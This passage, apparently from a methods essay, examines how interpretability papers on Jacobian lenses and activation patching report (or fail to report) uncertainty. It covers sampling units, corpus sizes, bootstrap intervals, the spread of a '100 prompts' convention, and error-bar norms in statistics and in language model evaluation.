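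A paper should also state what variation an interval reflects. Ostrow and colleagues plot bands of ±1 standard error around their measurements of J-lens directions. They repeated the analysis on independently sampled data, with five runs for two models and three for two larger ones, but they do not specify in the caption whether the bands reflect variation between runs. If they do, bands based on three runs would cover the true mean only about 58% of the time and those based on five about 63%, compared with 68% for large samples.

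*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about sampling uncertainty. It uses a J-lens to test whether a model internally distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. For each request, it counts the words related to refusal, risk or illegality among the lens's top 100 at every layer. The main score is the probability that a random dangerous request has a higher total than a random harmless one. Every reported quantity has a 95% interval from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the prompts. The paper resamples prompts rather than tokens because the tokens in one readout are strongly correlated. The intervals therefore describe how much the results would vary with other requests of the same kinds.

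Words such as "converged" and "saturated" mean little without a tolerance. A paper might report that the error, estimated by comparing lenses fitted to two halves of the corpus, is at most 8% of the lens's norm at any layer, and that the limit chosen beforehand was 10%. A reader who needs an error of at most 3% then knows to fit a better lens. For a single average, the tolerance can be a target half-width for the confidence interval.

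With the per-prompt values, other people can analyze the results differently. They can group the prompts by name instead of template, look for extreme values, or compare two components prompt by prompt, which is impossible with only two averages and two error bars. A thousand matrices are too large to publish, but a paper can publish one squared norm per prompt and a few lenses fitted to separate parts of the corpus. Readers also need the prompts. *jacobian-lens*, the code repository that accompanies *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes the test prompts but no text corpora, so a replication has to start with different text.

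### Nine papers from 2025 and 2026

The table below covers nine papers on language models, chosen by topic regardless of whether they report uncertainty. Four fit or use a Jacobian lens. The others are the circuit benchmark MIB and four patching studies, one each on copying a sequence, weighing evidence, noticing an injected concept and stating confidence. The table excludes papers mainly about the uncertainty of circuits, since they report it by design, and papers mainly about evading safety measurement.

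Nine papers are not a survey. Several of the patching studies are also unusually careful, so the table probably flatters the field.

| Paper | Prompts and units | Aggregate | Evidence on variation | What that evidence does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens | Mean Jacobian over positions, then over prompts | Sweep from 1 to 1,000 sequences; bars labelled "standard errors" | The score of a lens fitted to other sequences |
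| Prosvirnin and colleagues | 100 prompts for the lens; 313 dangerous requests and a harmless control set for the test | Probability that a dangerous request scores higher | 95% bootstrap intervals over prompts | A lens fitted to other prompts |
| Ostrow and colleagues | 512 articles for the lens; 80 test passages per run | Mean size and consistency of responses | Three or five runs on new data; bands of ±1 standard error | Other fitting corpora and other layers |
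| Mackey and colleagues | 1,000 or 2,000 sequences for the lens; 371 test items | Median rank and pass rate | Scores plotted against corpus size for two models; no intervals | The error of a given median rank |
| Mueller and colleagues (MIB) | Prompt sets for four tasks | Faithfulness, combined over circuit sizes | Held-out test prompts | A circuit found from other prompts |
| Makou and colleagues | 1,050 prompts to find each circuit, 225 to test it | Accuracy and overlap of circuits | Three independent draws of each task version | The exact size of the variation, with only three draws |
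| Li and colleagues | Unique matched pairs of prompts | Difference between two methods' scores | Interval from 1,000 cluster-bootstrap resamples | A new selection of heads |
| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | 30 prompts and 100 concepts, giving 1,620,000 trials in one experiment | Share of trials | Wilson intervals, and a bootstrap over positions | Other prompts and concepts |
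| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | 200 trials | Mean effect of steering | Bars of one standard error | The true mean, about a third of the time |

Even these few papers compute error bars over at least four different units: prompts, matched pairs, token positions and single trials. Readers can therefore learn very little by comparing the widths of error bars from different rows.

Several papers measure the uncertainty of a test but treat what they are testing as fixed. Li and colleagues treat their selected heads as fixed, and Prosvirnin and colleagues do the same with their lens, resampling only the requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues compare six models, each at full precision and in two compressed formats, so an error in one model's lens could look like a difference between models. The effect may be small, because a count over the top 100 words at every layer is coarse and should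 tolerate some error in the lens matrix. Computing the main score with two lenses, each fitted to half of the prompts, would show how much the score depends on the fit.

Mackey and colleagues give no intervals, but readers can get something similar by comparing their tables. On Llama-3.2-3B, the unmodified lens has an average median rank of 23.9 in one table, 22.0 in another and 20.6 in a third, where lower is better. For the third, they had refitted the lens on 2,000 sequences instead of 1,000, and other settings may also have differed. They find that readouts improve when they first project the activation onto the directions in which activations vary locally. The projection lowers the rank from 23.9 to 19.4 in the first table and from 22.0 to 19.7 in the second. The direction of the effect is consistent, but the gain falls from 4.5 to 2.3, and readers who saw only the first table would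 probably expect it to vary less.

Results on individual suites vary more. On the items with typing errors, the unmodified OLMo lens has a median rank of 14.5 in one table and 3 in another. Intervals from resampling the items would show how much of such a gap could come from the choice of items, and refitting the lens on new sequences would show how much could come from the lens.

The same paper also gives a useful example of adjusting the sample size to the estimate. Mackey and colleagues built a second lens from Jacobians restricted to the local directions, found that its variance was higher, and doubled its corpus. Most scores in their plots level off as the corpus grows, but this restricted lens was still improving on Qwen and, in some suites, on OLMo. They suggest that more data might resolve some of its problems, so it would be risky to conclude from its current scores that such a lens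 can't work.

### How 100 prompts became a convention

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lenses to 1,000 sequences. Their sweep showed only modest gains after the first ten, so the guidance in the *jacobian-lens* documentation is that quality "saturates quickly" and about 100 prompts is "usable". An invited reviewer observed in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the lens seems to work well with just ten prompts of 128 tokens.

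The advice became firmer as others repeated it. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, an online demonstration, describes about 100 prompts as useful for a first lens and notes that the released lenses use 1,000. Prosvirnin and colleagues write that Gurnee and colleagues recommend exactly 100, although the default in Gurnee and colleagues' paper is 1,000. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, the engineering analysis that replicated the lens on GPT-2-medium, attributes to Anthropic the claim that 100 prompts is the "saturation point". The original word was "usable", and the original sweep supports neither "recommended" nor "saturated".

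The number is common but far from universal.

| Source | Prompts used for the lens | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | 1,000 | Similar to pretraining data |
| Mackey and colleagues | 1,000 or 2,000 | Wikipedia |
| *jspace-lenses*, a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 | "Diverse prompts" |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | 100 in a pilot, then 1,000 | Web pages |
| Ostrow and colleagues | 512 | Wikipedia |
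| Prosvirnin and colleagues | 100 | Similar to pretraining data |
| *jacobian lens*, a collection of published lenses | 100 | Wikipedia |
| *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial chapter using Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | Wikipedia |
| *Anthropic's J-Lens* | 100 | Wikipedia |

Computing time is an understandable reason to stop at 100 prompts. The lens in the tutorial chapter took about 11 hours on a laptop, so 1,000 prompts would have taken more than four days. Many of these lenses also average over Wikipedia articles, while the original sweep used text resembling pretraining data, so the sweep's results describe a different population of text as well as a different model.

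Three of these projects examined the effect of corpus size. Gurnee and colleagues examined it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, using two benchmark scores, and Mackey and colleagues for one Qwen model and one OLMo model. Only the GPT-2-medium analysis measured the error of the matrix at each layer. The error differed fourfold between layers 4 and 20, which is evidence against reporting a single error for all layers, even within one model.

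That analysis supports using 100 prompts partly on the grounds that the error had by then fallen below the "cross-half" noise, the difference between lenses fitted to separate halves of the data. This is a weak criterion because, if each half had 50 prompts, their difference would on average be twice the error of the combined lens. The same ratio would hold for any sample split in half, so the combined lens would pass at any sample size. The analysis also found that the error falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, so it keeps shrinking as prompts are added. Going from 100 prompts to 400 would halve it, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the lens is used for.

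Nor does a larger number guarantee a better lens. *jspace-lenses* uses 1,000 prompts but estimates each Jacobian from 32 random probes, where an exact calculation would need 3,584 backward passes. Suppose the estimator is the standard one, with probes of random ±1 entries drawn afresh for each prompt. The squared error due to the probes is then about

(3,584 − 1) / (1,000 × 32) = 0.11

times the mean squared norm of the per-prompt Jacobians. The error itself is about a third of the typical size of one prompt's Jacobian, before counting any variation between prompts. A hundred exact Jacobians could easily give a more accurate matrix. The number of probes therefore has to appear next to the number of prompts, as it does in the description of this lens.

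The original code can fit lenses to separate slices of a corpus and merge the results, so users can run a split-half check on their own model without extra backward passes. They can then report the estimated error for each layer and how often the two lenses show the same top words on the study's own prompts.

If two lenses, each averaged over 50 texts, differ by 40% of the norm at some layer, the merged lens over all 100 texts has an error of about 20% there. Reducing this to 10% would take about 400 texts. A study that only reads layers with small errors can stop at 100 texts and explain why.

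### Reporting norms in other fields

Statisticians have known the formula for the Monte Carlo error since the method began, but for a long time they seldom reported it. Koehler, Brown and Haneuse (2009), in *On the Assessment of Monte Carlo Error in Simulation-Based Statistical Analyses*, surveyed articles published in leading statistics journals in 2007. More than 200 contained a simulation study, and only eight of those justified the number of repetitions or estimated the Monte Carlo error. Flegal and colleagues had earlier found that only three of the 39 papers that used MCMC in three journals in 2006 directly addressed the error of their estimates. A likely explanation is that authors could increase the number of repetitions until the results looked stable, and neither reviewers nor editors asked for more. Lack of expertise can't explain the omissions in either survey.

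Interpretability researchers can't enlarge their samples as easily as statisticians, who can usually run another ten thousand simulations overnight. Someone has to write new templates by hand, and a set of a few hundred prompts may contain only ten or twenty independent units.

Language model evaluation is a closer comparison. In 2024, Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended that researchers report a standard error with every benchmark score, cluster related questions and compare models using paired differences. Follow-up papers, including those by Bowyer and colleagues and by Wang, corrected and extended the method. Miller's advice has most visibly influenced software. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can compute clustered standard errors, and they are a central feature of *evalci*. Researchers who score a model with one of these tools get an error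 bar by default or by adding one argument. Patching code could provide one just as easily, since it already computes a value for each prompt before averaging.

Conference checklists also cover error bars. The 2025 checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks whether a paper reports suitable and correctly defined error bars or equivalent information. Its guidelines ask authors to state which sources of variation the bars capture, how they computed them, what they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The responsible-research checklist for the main computational linguistics conferences asks authors to report descriptive statistics such as error bars and to say whether a result is a mean, a maximum or a single run. AAAI's reproducibility checklist asks for measures of variation or confidence as well as averages.

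These rules would improve many interpretability papers, but an author can satisfy them without measuring the uncertainty due to prompts. The NeurIPS guidelines' examples of variation include the train/test split, initialisation and the random drawing of a parameter. An author who trains five sparse autoencoders with different random seeds and reports the SD of their scores can truthfully answer "yes", even if all five scores come from the same text. For a claim about one fixed language model, variation between prompts is often the larger concern. The organisers could address this by adding "choice of prompts" to the list of examples.

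### Objections to reporting

Some researchers argue that a large effect needs no error bar, and they are often right about the main result. In the introspection experiment with two injected concepts, Qwen named one position in 38.0% of trials and the other in 2.9%, and no reasonable choice of sampling unit makes that difference disappear. If patching has the predicted effect on all of 20 independent prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of prompts on which it has that effect is 83% to 100%, and "20 of 20" may be all a reader needs.

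But whether an effect counts as large depends on its standard error, which depends on the unit. The average of 0.42 logits is 5.4 standard errors from zero if the 200 prompts are independent, and 2.5 if they come from ten templates. An author who skips the calculation because the effect is obvious is usually assuming the more favourable figure. Papers also tend to make several claims beyond the main one, such as that one head matters more than another or that an effect peaks at a certain layer, and these have much smaller margins. The J-lens outperformed the logit lens clearly enough to see with ten sequences, but the differences between the five recipes that Gurnee and colleagues tried were too small to rank reliably without knowing the error.

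Testing the same prompts at many layers doesn't remove the need for an error bar. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-Lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, but all 11 results came from the same 60 test prompts, so they aren't independent.

Only some of these items require much extra computation. Standard errors, template averages and most bootstraps need only the per-prompt values that the experiment has already produced, provided those values were saved.

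Measuring a lens's sampling uncertainty takes little beyond extra storage. On GPT-2-medium, fitting 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one GPU, and *Anthropic's J-Lens* gives about 6.7 hours for the full 1,000-prompt recipe. A researcher with 1,000 prompts can divide them into ten sets of 100, fit a lens to each, measure how much the ten lenses differ, and then merge them. This takes the same computation as a single fit and also shows, for every layer, how reliable a lens fitted to only 100 prompts would have been.

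Some circuit searches take too much compute to repeat many times. A hundred bootstrap repetitions of every extraction by Makou and colleagues would take more than 70,000 GPU-hours, which most groups can't spare. The NeurIPS checklist lets authors answer "no" on error bars if they give a reason, and one of its examples is that error bars would take too much computation. It is better to report what the available compute allows. Authors can find two circuits from separate halves of the prompts and report their overlap and their accuracy on fresh prompts. This takes about as much compute as one additional search and gives a rough idea of the circuit's stability. An author who can't do even that can still report the number of independent units and release the per-prompt scores of the final circuit.

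The most serious objection to reporting a standard error is that readers may mistake a small one for the total error, although it leaves out errors from a poor approximation, an unsuitable ablation or an unrepresentative set of templates. Collecting more prompts from the same templates makes this misunderstanding worse, because it shrinks the standard error but not the other errors.

Leaving out the standard error does not solve the problem, because readers also infer precision from a large n and from the number of decimals. A paper can reduce the misunderstanding by stating, next to the interval, the population sampled and the choices that stayed fixed. *The Jacobian lens* does this for its 100-prompt lens, noting that the fit used raw Wikipedia text without chat formatting. A standard error over Wikipedia passages would not account for the change to conversations, and the note lets readers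 see this. Ostrow and colleagues list as limitations that they fitted their lenses to one dataset and examined only one layer and one range of token distances per model.

Such statements help careful readers more than hurried ones, who may remember only the narrow interval. When the author suspects that a fixed choice matters more than the prompts, it is better to vary that choice and report the results side by side. If a head's average effect is 0.42 ± 0.05 under one ablation and 0.15 ± 0.05 under another, readers can see that the total uncertainty is larger than 0.05.
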